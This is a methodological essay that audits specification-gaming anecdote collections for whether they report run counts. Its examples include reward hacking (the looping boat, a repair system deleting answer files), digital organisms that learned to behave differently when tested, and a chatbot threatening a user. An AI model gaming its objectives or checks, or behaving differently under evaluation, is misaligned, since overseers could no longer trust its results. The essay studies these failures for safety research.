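# How rarely collections of specification-gaming anecdotes report the number of runs

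## The two collections and what a number of runs would add

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the standard example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. But CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The boat steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong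 way, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

An exploit is the loophole or bug that a system uses in one reported case, such as the three reappearing targets in Clark and Amodei's example. Finding an exploit once doesn't show how often it would turn up if somebody repeated the training. Clark and Amodei didn't report the number of runs, and this omission recurs throughout the two collections from which most people know such stories. One is the specification-gaming list, a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has maintained since 2018. The other is the digital-evolution collection, a paper of anecdotes by researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

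### How Krakovna assembled the list

The list opened in April 2018 with 30 entries. Krakovna took most of them from existing lists of AI systems misbehaving, compiled by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. She put the entries into one format and shortened or clarified some of the summaries. Anyone could propose more through a web form, which had brought in another 20 by the time she looked back on the project. A note under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the list's announcement on the Alignment Forum, mentions new submissions after a spell of public attention. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at around 60 by April 2020.

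When the list held about 50 entries, Krakovna estimated that creating and maintaining it had taken her around 10 hours. That is about 12 minutes an entry, enough to read a summary and tidy it. She credited the hard work of finding and summarising the examples to the people who had made the earlier lists or filled in the form. Many entries are therefore second-hand or third-hand. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, asks readers who want to cite one of his examples to cite the paper it came from, and the spreadsheet makes that possible. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet in a public code repository, each entry has separate fields for the original source and for whoever passed the example on. The entry on a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it credits Irpan and links to the 2017 paper behind his account. A reader who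 wants to know how many times the robot's makers trained it can start with that paper.

Krakovna also filtered the submissions, keeping behaviours that were clearly hacks and rejecting those that were merely surprising or poor. This is sensible curation, but it means that every entry describes a system that exploited a loophole. Nobody would have filled in the submission form for a system that had an equally inviting loophole and did the task properly anyway.

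She has described using the list for both outreach and research. People who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, and she found that reply much harder to sustain against 50 examples. In research, the entries helped her separate badly designed rewards, as with the boat, from badly implemented ones, as with a program playing the Atari game Q\*bert that found a bug worth millions of points. Neither use requires knowing how often each behavior occurs. If the argument is that designers cannot foresee every loophole, 50 different loopholes seen once each support it better than one loophole seen 50 times.

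### How the digital-evolution anecdotes were chosen

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from the experimenters themselves. In digital evolution, a researcher writes a fitness function, which scores each candidate program or creature, and the computer repeatedly breeds from the high scorers with random mutations. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. From these they chose 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and the people behind each chosen submission became co-authors.

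The organisers called the result a "greatest hits" collection. They wanted to preserve stories that had passed between laboratories by word of mouth and were "prone to error and outright loss". They also wanted to persuade biologists who dismissed digital evolution as only a simulation. Researchers in the field often told such biologists these stories, but Lehman and colleagues conceded that hearsay made a weak argument, so they promised a written, "fact-checked" record with first-hand accounts. A person who ran an experiment is a far better witness than someone who heard about it, but the fact-checking confirms only that the event happened. A witness can reliably report that a creature fell over instead of walking without mentioning how many other attempts produced walkers.

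Not all 32 anecdotes are about specification gaming. The organisers sorted them into four groups. The first two, fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and bugs that evolution exploited, fit the term reasonably well. The other two cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and results that resemble living nature. For example, one digital organism did what its makers wanted but surprised them by evolving a step counter to stop exactly at the end of a food trail.

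The two collections also overlap, so adding 60 to 32 would count some entries twice. At least eleven entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* credit the digital-evolution paper, including the landing software that overflowed a force calculation and the program-repair system that "fixed" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list.

### Runs, creatures and rollouts

Most of the confusion about frequency comes from counting the wrong unit. Suppose a laboratory runs the same evolutionary process 20 times to produce simulated creatures that jump. In each run, the computer maintains a population of 300 creatures, scores their jumps and breeds from the best for a fixed number of generations. Eighteen runs end with creatures that jump. The other two end with creatures that jam a foot into the simulated floor and are flung upwards by a bug in the physics.

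| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One complete training or evolution process, from its starting point to its end | The laboratory makes 20 |
| Seed | The number that fixes a run's random choices | Each run has its own |
| Replicate | An independent repeat of a run under the same conditions (the usual word in digital evolution) | Each of the 20 runs |
| Population member | One of the individuals that evolve together within a run | One creature out of 300 |
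| Rollout | One episode played by an already trained system | One test jump by a finished creature |
| Numerator | The number of runs that showed the exploit | 2 |
| Denominator | The number of runs in which it could have appeared | 20 |

The exploit's frequency is 2 in 20, or 10 percent of runs.

Counting creatures instead of runs would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 20 final populations contain 6,000 creatures, and if every creature in the two bad runs has the trick, the count is 600 in 6,000. That is still 10 percent, but it looks like the result of a very large study. The creatures in a population are relatives, so a single lucky mutation can spread to all 300, and the laboratory has seen the accident happen only twice. Worse, somebody who looks at one bad run alone will find the trick in all 300 creatures. Lehman and colleagues describe a real case in which counting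 individuals would be badly misleading. A program-repair system scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of the way the test was written, that candidate and all its peers then received perfect scores. A tally of perfect scorers would have counted one deletion many times.

Rollouts mislead in a different way. If the laboratory tested one of the floor-jamming creatures 50 times from slightly different starting positions, and it used the bug in 45 of them, 90 percent would be an accurate figure for that creature. It wouldn't show how often evolution produces such a creature, because all 50 rollouts come from a single run. *Specification gaming examples in AI* quotes a similar case, in which an agent in a learned simulation moves so that the monsters never shoot a fireball "in some rollouts". Even an exact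 figure in place of "some" would describe only how that agent plays, not what a second training run would produce.

When researchers test a finished model, such as a chatbot, "run" usually shifts to mean one complete attempt at a task. The shift is harmless as long as the report states which kind of run is meant.

The denominator should include only runs in which the exploit was possible. If the laboratory had repaired the floor before its last five runs, the exploit could not have appeared in them, and the right figure would be 2 in 15, about 13 percent.

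Recording how many runs showed the exploit helps in judging whether a repair worked. Suppose the laboratory repairs the bug after all 20 runs, makes five new ones, and sees no floor-jamming. At the old rate of 10 percent, five clean runs would occur with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, even if the repair had done nothing. If the exploit had appeared in all 20 original runs, five clean ones would be strong evidence that the repair worked. An anecdote without these counts would be the same in both cases.

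### Possible, common in one setup, common across systems

People use these stories to support three claims: that an exploit is possible, that it is common under a given setup, and that exploits of this sort are common across AI systems. A single true story is enough to show that the exploit is possible, even if it never appears in any other run.

The condition "if true" matters, though. Branwen keeps his list of examples on a page called *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which is mainly about a different story, in which a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs had learned to tell the time of day instead. Teachers had long used the story as a warning. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigates its origins and concludes that it "probably never happened". The first-hand testimony in the digital-evolution collection and the source links in Branwen's list help a good deal in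 establishing whether their anecdotes are true.

A single anecdote shows little more about how common an exploit is under a given setup than that its rate is above zero. An experimenter who saw the exploit on the only run ever made has some reason to think it frequent, and one who saw it once in 10,000 runs has excellent reason to think it rare, but both would submit the same anecdote. Supporting the claim that an exploit is common requires the number of runs that showed it and the total number of runs, both from a described setup. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often various language models game the task in eight settings, each built with a known opportunity to do so. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks, and the file describing one of them is empty. The model games the specification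 if it invents an answer that passes the automatic check and does not admit that the description was missing. The paper reports a rate with an error bar for each model in each setting.

This measurement, though careful, doesn't show how common specification gaming is across AI systems in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose their settings because a loophole was present, and deliberately made some of the exploits easy so that they could compare weaker models with stronger ones. Their average therefore describes only those eight settings. A general estimate would require a sample of systems picked without regard to whether they had gamed anything. Neither collection is close to such a sample, and neither was meant to be one.

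Their makers have nonetheless concluded that the behaviour they collected is common. Krakovna and colleagues wrote, "These behaviours are common, and we have collected around 60 examples so far." Readers will naturally take the examples as support for the claim, although the sentence does not quite offer them as proof and the nine DeepMind researchers may well have had their own experience to go on. Six years later, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cited their post to support the statement that reinforcement-learning agents commonly hack flawed evaluation functions during training. Lehman and colleagues drew the inference more explicitly, concluding that the "diversity and abundance" of their anecdotes suggest that surprise in digital evolution is common rather than exceptional. Yet in their discussion they had left the prevalence of surprise to future work and proposed a survey of how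 often researchers experience it. DeepMind (2022) was similarly cautious about a sister spreadsheet on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the specification rewards only the intended behaviour, and invited others to investigate how likely the problem is in practice.

Ninety replies to one call on some mailing lists suggest that many practitioners have an anecdote to report. But the share of researchers who have seen an exploit can be much larger than the share of runs that produce it. If an exploit appears in 1 run out of 500, a researcher who makes 1,000 independent runs over several years will see it at least once with probability 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. A survey of such researchers would therefore find that most of them had an anecdote about it.

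## Checking the specification-gaming list entry by entry

Readers of the specification-gaming list see its short descriptions first, and many will read no further. An audit should therefore start by checking whether any description gives the number of runs that produced the exploit or the number of runs the researchers made. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the saved copy of the spreadsheet, suits this purpose because Krakovna can still edit the live version, while the saved text stays fixed and lets a second person repeat the count on the same words.

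### What an entry contains

The copy has 62 entries. The file has 74 lines, but two are headers and ten continue entries that contain line breaks.

Each entry has eight fields: a title, a description, a link to a video or image, the authors and year, the name of the original source, a link to that source, the name of whoever passed the example on, and a link to where they did so. There is no field for the number of runs, the learning method, or whether anybody later closed the loophole. Of the 62 entries, 28 have something in the video or image field. A clip is good evidence that the behaviour happened, but it typically shows a single rollout of one trained system.

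A count of runs could therefore appear only in the description. Some descriptions are just eleven words long, but others have plenty of room for a count. The longest, about digital organisms that evolved to behave differently while under test, has more than 100 words.

### A rule that a second person could apply

The coder reads only each entry's title and description, not the linked material, because the aim is to find out what readers can learn from the list itself. If a description omits a run count that the original paper reports, the coder still marks the entry as having no information on the number of runs. Finding out what the researchers recorded would require reading their papers.

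The four codes are easiest to understand using the imaginary laboratory from earlier, where 2 of 20 runs produced creatures that exploited a bug in the simulated floor.

| Code | A description that would get it |
|---|---|
| No information | Creatures jam a foot into the floor and fly upwards |
| Frequency word only | Creatures occasionally jam a foot into the floor |
| Numerator or denominator only | In two runs, creatures jammed a foot into the floor |
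| Both | In two of 20 runs, creatures jammed a foot into the floor |

Four further instructions deal with most disagreements:

1. An entry gets the highest code that any part of its description supports, even if the description covers several exploits and the phrase applies to only one.
2. A number counts only if it is a number of runs.
3. A frequency word counts whatever it refers to (runs, rollouts, individuals), but the coder writes down which.
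4. The mere fact that the exploit happened doesn't count as a numerator. Every entry implies at least one run with the exploit, so counting it would give all 62 entries a numerator and make the code useless.

The third instruction is deliberately generous, so that a poor result can't be blamed on an overly strict rule. Frequency words tend to be vague about their unit, and a coder who accepted only those that clearly referred to runs would discard almost all of them.

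A keyword search could not replace reading each entry, because words that suggest repeated runs can mean something else. "Run" appears in the entry on a creature that was supposed to stick to the ceiling, where it means one test of one creature. "Replicate" appears in the entry on digital organisms, where it refers to the organisms reproducing, not to repeating an experiment. The entry on the program-repair system uses "always" to describe the repaired sorting program's output. In an entry on a text generator, OpenAI's researchers explain that flipping the sign of the reward "would usually" produce incoherent text, but this describes the ordinary effect of such a bug. In their case a second sign also flipped and the model produced fluent obscenities, though the entry does not indicate how often.

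The descriptions also contain plenty of numbers. The program that played Q\*bert gained close to a million points. A robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker got a success probability of 1.0 without doing so. That number is the output of the classifier the robot had fooled, though a careless reader could mistake it for an exploit rate of 100 percent.

### Five hard cases

The entry for OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment lists four exploits. In one, hiders learn to take a box and run away with it endlessly. According to the quoted passage, this happened in "rare cases" when training included no penalty for leaving the play area. The entry is coded "frequency word only" because the phrase describes what the hiders *learn*, which is the outcome of a training run. It is still a weak statement about runs, since "cases" might mix runs made under different settings, and the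 other three exploits (surfing on boxes, removing ramps, launching off ramps) have no frequency phrase.

The World Models entry describes an agent whose monsters never shoot a fireball "in some rollouts". It gets the same code, with rollouts as the unit.

The "Playing dumb" entry is harder to check. A researcher wanted to limit the replication rate of digital organisms. After each mutation, his system paused to measure the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment, and so survived. He then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder for the organisms to detect. They evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only with a certain probability, which let them pass the test "some percentage of the time".

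That phrase meets the definition of a frequency word because an exact percentage could replace it. The percentage would be the share of tests that an organism passes, which makes it comparable to "in some rollouts", and not the share of experiments in which evolution arrived at the strategy. A second coder could reasonably object that chance is part of the trick, so the phrase explains how the exploit works and not how often it arises. It still counts under the generous rule, though it is the most doubtful of the four.

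In the entry on testing a strategy game, "several AIs" developed ways to crash the game, because a program that was about to lose had a better chance of surviving selection if the game crashed first. "Several" counts individual programs, which might come from separate runs or might be relatives within one population that inherited a single invention. The plural "ways" suggests more than one invention but doesn't show how many runs were involved. The code for this entry is "frequency word only", with individuals as the unit.

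The last case is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that designed fleets for a competition in the game Trillion Credit Squadron. It won "two years in a row" with fleets that exploited the rules, for instance by spending the whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The quoted phrase is an exact number rather than a frequency word, but it counts competitions. A run of Eurisko would be one process of designing a fleet, and the description doesn't include the number of runs, so the code is "no information". Treating each competition as one attempt at a task would give a numerator of two but no denominator, because the description doesn't include the total number of competitions Eurisko entered.

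### The result

| Code | Entries | Share of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 58 | 94% |
| Frequency word only | 4 | 6% |
| Numerator or denominator only | 0 | 0% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

The hard cases barely change these figures. A strict coder who accepted only frequency words about runs would keep hide-and-seek and drop the other three, leaving 61 entries with no information and one with a frequency word. A lenient coder who accepted Eurisko's two competitions would have 57 entries with no information, four with a frequency word and one with a numerator. Under any reading, no entry has both a numerator and a denominator, so a reader cannot work out how often any single exploit occurred from the list alone.

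When an entry gives no number of runs, readers may infer frequency from the verb tense. Many descriptions are in the present tense, which can narrate a single event or describe a regular occurrence. According to one entry, a reimplementation of AlphaGo "learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move". One training run would be enough to justify that sentence, though it reads as a claim about every run. The tense also varies between entries from the same source. Three entries come from Karl Sims's 1994 paper on evolved virtual creatures. In the copy, the creatures that clap their body parts together "exploit" a bug, while the creatures that twitch "exploited" one, but this difference is not evidence that clapping occurred more regularly.

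Summarising the original sources may have removed some frequency phrases, and the copy allows a rough check. Twelve of the 62 descriptions quote at least a full sentence from a source, and these contain two of the four frequency phrases (hide-and-seek and World Models). The other 50 contain the remaining two. This fits the suspicion that summarising removes such phrases, but four cases are far too few to establish it. If the four phrases were distributed at random among the 62 entries, two or more would fall in the twelve descriptions with quotations about one time in six.

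*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes the known cases of specification gaming as "largely catalogued observationally", meaning that somebody notices after training or deployment that a system has found a shortcut. The paper's own experiment instead uses an environment deliberately built with a gap between the reward and the real aim, so that the effect of a remedy on that gap can be measured. The description fits the list well. A researcher who notices an exploit in one run can still check how the other runs ended and record the total, but the spreadsheet has no field to prompt this.

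### Where the links lead

An auditor who wants the missing run counts has to follow the links to the original sources. The table classifies these 62 links by the kind of page they open.

| The link leads to | Entries |
|---|---|
| A paper | 40 |
| A post by a research laboratory | 7 |
| Another blog or web article | 4 |
| A video | 3 |
| A press article | 3 |
| A tweet | 1 |
| A forum comment | 1 |
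| A bug report | 1 |
| Presentation slides | 1 |
| A project page | 1 |

Papers make up 65 percent and are the most promising group, since they usually have a methods section where the number of runs would belong. Five of the seven laboratory posts are OpenAI's. The other sources in the table are progressively less promising, and no one would expect a tweet or forum comment to include a table of seeds. In the tweet, someone describes connecting a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner and rewarding it for speed and for not touching its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. The forum comment, about an image classifier that evolved to infer labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive, appears in a discussion of Microsoft's system for ranking its employees.

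The classification also understates how much research the list draws on, because some entries name a paper but link to something else. Two entries name *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, as their source. The entry on the game Pong links to DeepMind's post about the work, and the entry on a simulated robot hand links to OpenAI's. An auditor should look for the paper before giving up on entries like these.

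The opposite problem is a link to a paper that may not contain the story. In one entry, a simulated footballer kicks the ball out of bounds so that the goalkeeper has to throw it back in, which leaves the goal open. The entry cites a conference presentation but links to the accompanying paper, and the exploit may have come up only in the talk. Similarly, an entry on simulated runners with strange gaits cites talks at a 2017 conference but links to a 2018 paper.

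The attributions also need checking. Both Eurisko entries link to the same magazine-style article, *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*, but the authors field reads "Johnson, 1984" for one and "Lenat, 1983" for the other. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which probably explains why his name is there, but a reader who copied the second citation would credit him with writing an article about his own program.

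For a few entries, it is unclear what a run would be. Kotaku, a games website, reported in 2016 that computer-controlled ships in the online game *Elite Dangerous* were attacking players with absurdly powerful weapons. The quoted explanation is that a networking fault let the ships merge the properties of different weapons. The description includes no training process whose repeats one could count. One could perhaps count encounters between ships and players, but that would measure how often a fault appeared in a live game. Another entry describes how planners that use a learned model tend to choose routes through the parts of the world that the model represents worst. Researchers have noted this as a general pattern, so there is no particular event to count. Omitting the number of runs is a smaller failing in these two entries than in an entry about a laboratory experiment.

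### Why 62 entries are not 62 independent cases

The list's entries do not match papers or exploits one to one. The 62 entries come from 52 distinct sources, because eight sources supply 18 of them. Sims's paper and a 2018 paper on learning rewards from human preferences in Atari games provide three entries each. The other six sources provide two each: Weimer's paper on program repair, the paper on Q\*bert, a paper on software that plays Nintendo games, the work by Christiano and colleagues, the article on Eurisko, and the digital-evolution collection itself.

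Splitting a source into several entries is misleading in some cases but not in others. The three entries from the Atari paper concern three different games, and in each one the agent exploited a fault in the learned reward. These are separate pieces of evidence because an agent learns each game separately. The two Q\*bert entries concern one game and come from one paper. In one, the program repeatedly lures an opponent off a cliff for extra lives, and in the other it triggers the bug worth nearly a million points. If both behaviors came from the same batch of training runs, each would have its own count of occurrences but they would share one total number of runs, and an auditor who treated them as unrelated would count those runs twice.

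Some entries also combine exploits that should have been split. The hide-and-seek entry has four exploits, and "Playing dumb" has two successive ones. A count by exploit would therefore differ from both 62 and 52, and the length of the list is a poor measure of how many times exploits were observed.

Fourteen of the list's 62 entries, or 23 percent, overlap with the digital-evolution collection. Twelve list Lehman and colleagues in the credit field, and two more list their paper as the original source. In one of those two, a genetic algorithm searching for stable arrangements of carbon placed all the atoms on top of one another. In the other, a tic-tac-toe program made moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory. Branwen, the next most frequent name in the credit field, appears in ten entries.

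Fourteen is the minimum overlap, because an anecdote can be in both collections without the list crediting Lehman and colleagues. At least ten other entries describe evolved programs or creatures without that credit, including one about a circuit that was meant to become an oscillator but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The 14 entries also may not correspond to 14 of the collection's 32 anecdotes, since the list splits sources into separate entries and the collection may group them. Because they overlap, the two collections do not provide independent support for each other.

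### How far the copy represents the live list

The repository has held the copy since April 2024, but most of the entries are older. Of the 62 entries, 32 are dated 2017 to 2019 and none is from 2020. The only entry from 2021 describes a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for maximum forward velocity and produced a numerical overflow. The header links to the goal misgeneralisation spreadsheet, which DeepMind announced in October 2022, so the copy was probably exported after that.

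The live list has been longer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, published in October 2023, puts it at over 70 examples, which would be at least nine more than the copy has. Longterm Wiki's reference page about the list, *specification gaming examples database*, describes it as "hundreds of examples". That is several times any dated count, and the page gives no count of its own, so the phrase looks like an exaggeration.

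Some entries may also have been removed from the list. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), which described the list, mentioned a model that judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. The copy has no such entry, although it has the mushrooms and the falling creatures that Hackaday also mentioned. Krakovna may have decided that the ruler example didn't fit her definition. The model made a mistake by learning a misleading cue from its training photographs, but it is debatable whether it gamed anything.

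The wording may have changed too. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 capture of Krakovna's announcement includes special thanks to Peter Vamplew, a researcher whose line-following robot is on the list, for help with "more structured and informative descriptions". The acknowledgement is undated, so the copy might already include his changes, but that seems unlikely because its descriptions are so irregular. Some are quotations, some are fragments, and one is a paragraph-long story. A more structured format could well include a place for the number of runs, but it could also separate the intended goal from the observed behaviour and still leave out frequency. The zero in the results table therefore applies only to the copy, and extending it to the live list would require coding that list again.

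The copy's age shows most in its coverage of language models. Its only entry on them is the text generator with the flipped signs, from 2019. The live list has at some point had at least two more, both about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In one, the chatbot tried repeatedly to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. In the other, it threatened a philosophy professor and then deleted its messages. Under the coding rule, neither would count as more than "no information". "Repeatedly" refers to attempts on one user, and readers aren't told how many other users asked similar questions and got sensible answers.

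*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent cases. It presents 26 anecdotes as a sequel to the digital-evolution collection and includes a section on foundation models, the large models trained on internet data that underlie current chatbots. Krakovna, Lehman and Clune, who worked on the two older collections, are among its authors. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new first-hand accounts. The other ten come from interviews and publications, in some cases with details that the researchers supplied on request. A public repository accepts further submissions.

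Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged demonstrations, in which researchers build a test to see whether a model will resort to something like blackmail. They prefer behaviour that surprised people who were working on something else, which makes for better anecdotes. But researchers who build a test for a behaviour normally repeat it and count the results, while those who stumble on the behaviour have had no reason to keep a tally. The selection rule therefore probably excludes many of the cases that would have been reported with the number of runs.

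First-hand testimony can supply some of the frequency words that the spreadsheet lacks. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy, helped to develop Cicero, a program that negotiates with human players in writing. He recalls that Cicero "sometimes" left an ally's message unanswered when the ally had rejected its plan. After making a move that an ally would dislike, it would "quite often" open the next round by apologising for not having seen the message in time. This is shrewd play, not specification gaming, but the rule can still code it as frequency word only, with moments in a game as the unit. Zijlstra watched the program closely enough to know that the excuse worked less well when Cicero repeated it to the same player, but he doesn't report how many games Cicero used it in, or how many gave it the opportunity.

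## Checking the digital-evolution anecdotes

The digital-evolution collection has much more room for run counts than the specification-gaming list, since a typical anecdote takes a long paragraph or more. But none of its 32 anecdotes gives both the total number of runs and the number that showed the surprising result. Three give some of this information, and none of those three is about specification gaming.

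### How 27 headings become 32 anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues report 32 anecdotes but don't number them, and their paper has only 27 anecdote headings. Some headings cover several anecdotes. For example, one covers an optical design with a lens over 20 metres thick, carbon atoms piled onto a single point, and a map of underground rock that no seismologist would accept.

Counting one anecdote for each contributing team under a heading brings the total to 32, with eight in each of the four categories. The heading just described yields three. Three others yield two each:

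- creatures that fell or somersaulted instead of walking or jumping (Karl Sims, then Peter Krcah)
- creatures that exploited faults in simulated physics (Sims again, then Nick Cheney and colleagues)
- robot arms that got round a disabled part (two separate teams)

The match with the announced total suggests that the organisers counted roughly this way, though nothing in the paper confirms it. Under this rule, a few bundles count as single anecdotes. The one about GenProg, the program-repair system, includes three exploits: the empty list, the deleted answer files, and programs that slept forever to stay under a limit on processor time. Peter Bentley's evolved tables and evolved dance music also count as one. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is not coded separately because it appears only as a comparison within another team's story. Splitting these bundles would give more than 32 anecdotes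 but no additional run counts.

The first two categories are hard to separate. One draft of the paper lists the lens, carbon and rock stories under simulator bugs, while a later arrangement lists them under misspecified fitness functions. The table below uses the later arrangement. Moving the three stories back would change the first two rows but not the totals.

### The result by category

The coding rule is the same as for the list, except that in the two categories without exploits, the surprising result is counted instead.

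| Category | Anecdotes | Both | Numerator or denominator only | Frequency word only (at least) | No information (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unintended debugging | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Exceeded expectations | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 32 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 15 |

The last two columns are bounds because prose of this length contains many stray uses of "some" and "often", and coders will disagree about which of them describe the surprise. In the 14 anecdotes, the link between such a word and the surprise is reasonably direct. A more lenient coder would move some of the 15 into that group.

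Many exact numbers in the anecdotes are not counts of runs. Thompson's circuit took 5,000 generations, all in a single run. A six-legged robot was set the task of walking with its feet on the ground 0 percent of the time, and it learned to do so. The art competition that exhibited a set of evolved images accepted 35.5 percent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 percent. Those percentages measure how selective the judges were, not how often evolution produces a picture good enough to exhibit.

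### Four statements that come near a count

The anecdote that comes closest to reporting a rate concerns Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how evolution builds complex features. The hardest function available to their programs was EQU, which determines whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. According to the anecdote, EQU evolved in "about half the replicate experimental populations". None of the four codes covers a proportion reported without counts. "About half" gives neither the number of populations that evolved EQU nor the total, but it is clearly more informative than "sometimes", so the nearest code is "numerator or denominator only".

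The proportion, which is the best statistic in the collection, measures how often EQU evolved, not how often the surprise occurred. The researchers had hoped to see EQU evolve, but they were surprised that some of the mutations leading up to it had made the organisms worse off at the time. The anecdote reports "several cases" of this, plus two cases in which a mutation cut fitness by half. It is unclear whether a "case" is a population or a single mutation.

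The anecdote about the step-counting organism states more clearly how many runs produced the behaviour. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded Avida organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers assumed that the best possible strategy would overshoot by one step. The anecdote reports that "in one run of evolution" an organism achieved a perfect score by counting its steps, but it doesn't give the total number of runs. The original paper, *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013), reports finding the step counter in only one of 50 evolved populations.

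In Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, some programs evolved into parasites that reproduced by executing a neighbour's copying code. Others became hyper-parasites, which captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. According to the anecdote, complex ecologies of this kind appeared the first time the system ran without crashing. Taken literally, this is one run out of one, because the crashed runs ended before an ecology could develop and don't belong in the denominator. But the anecdote gives no total for later runs, so it gets the label "numerator or denominator only".

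Success on the first working run is still better evidence than a success reported without its run number. If only a tenth of Tierra runs produced such ecologies, Ray would have had a one in ten chance of seeing them on the first one. But a first-run success also makes a better story, and someone whose parasites appeared on the fortieth run might not say which run it was.

The fourth statement describes how often something happened but gives no number. In Aevol, another evolution simulator, organisms can secrete a substance that helps their neighbours, but making it lowers their own fitness. Researchers evolved populations while this penalty was small, then increased it. Most populations quickly lost their secretion genes, but some "consistently did not, even when loss experiments were repeated many times". The surviving secretion genes often overlapped with genes the organism needed for its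 own metabolism, so a mutation that removed a secretion gene would also damage a metabolic one.

The anecdote's denominator is "many times" and its numerators are "most" and "some", so it gets "frequency word only". It is also unclear what the words count. Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, started several replicate populations from each founding organism and found that some founders' descendants resisted the loss better than others'. "Consistently" probably refers to repeats from the same founder. There are therefore two rates to report: the share of founders whose descendants resisted, and the share of repeats in which a given founder's descendants did so. Frénoy and colleagues also measured how much secretion remained, so anyone counting the populations that "kept" their genes would first have to decide how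 much secretion was enough.

### What the frequency words count

| Anecdote | Phrase | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | "some" somersaulted | Creatures |
| Krcah's jumping creatures | "occasionally" static towers | Runs or creatures |
| GenProg | "often" finds loopholes | Uses of the system |
| Organisms that played dumb | a task done "half of the time" | One organism's actions |
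| Sims's swimming creatures | "some" exploited the bug | Creatures |
| Tic-tac-toe player | "a lot of wins" | Matches |
| Aircraft-landing software | force "sometimes" came out as zero | Force calculations |
| NERO's wall-climbing robots | "consistently" evolved | Probably runs |
| Robots signalling with lights | misleading signals "in some cases" | Unclear, perhaps runs |
| Light-seeking robots | "often" moved in unusual ways | Robots |
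| Bentley's tables | "multiple" designs | Designs |
| Evolved art | "many" images recognisable | Images |
| Creatures with useless body parts | "sometimes" had them | Creatures |
| Aevol's costly genes | "most", "some", "many times" | Populations |

Few of these phrases describe runs. The weakest is "half of the time", which is included for consistency with the list, where the same story was counted as having a frequency word because of "some percentage of the time". "A lot of wins" is nearly as weak, because it describes how well the tic-tac-toe player's memory-exhausting moves worked against its classmates' programs, and evolution might have found those moves in one run or in every run.

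"Consistently" is the strongest frequency word in the two categories about exploits. In the video game NERO, players train a squad of robots that evolve during play, and they put up walls so that the robots learn to go round them. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls instead, because of a bug in the game engine. The word implies that somebody saw this happen repeatedly, but it is compatible with a wide range of rates. A developer who saw the wiggle in five sessions out of five would surely call it consistent, but an exploit that occurred in only 55 percent of sessions would still show up in all five about one time in twenty.

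In Krcah's experiment, by contrast, evolution exploited the scoring rule only "occasionally". He bred creatures to jump and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most results were what he wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7. The exceptions were tall, motionless towers, which scored well because their centres of gravity started high. Readers can tell that the loophole was open throughout and that evolution usually did the task anyway, which almost no entry in the specification-gaming list conveys. But the anecdote doesn't make clear whether a few runs ended in towers or whether towers appeared among the jumpers within a run.

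To close this loophole, Krcah changed the score to measure how high a creature's initially lowest block rose. He then got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked the pole's foot, their lowest block at the start, off the ground and somersaulted. The anecdote gives the frequency of this more interesting exploit only as "some evolved individuals", which is vaguer than its wording for the earlier one.

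The GenProg anecdote shows that words like "sometimes" and "often" are unreliable estimates of frequency. In consecutive sentences, strange behaviour "sometimes" results and evolution "often" uncovers clever loopholes. Both may be true if evolution can find a loophole without producing anything very strange, but readers who remember different sentences will come away with different rates.

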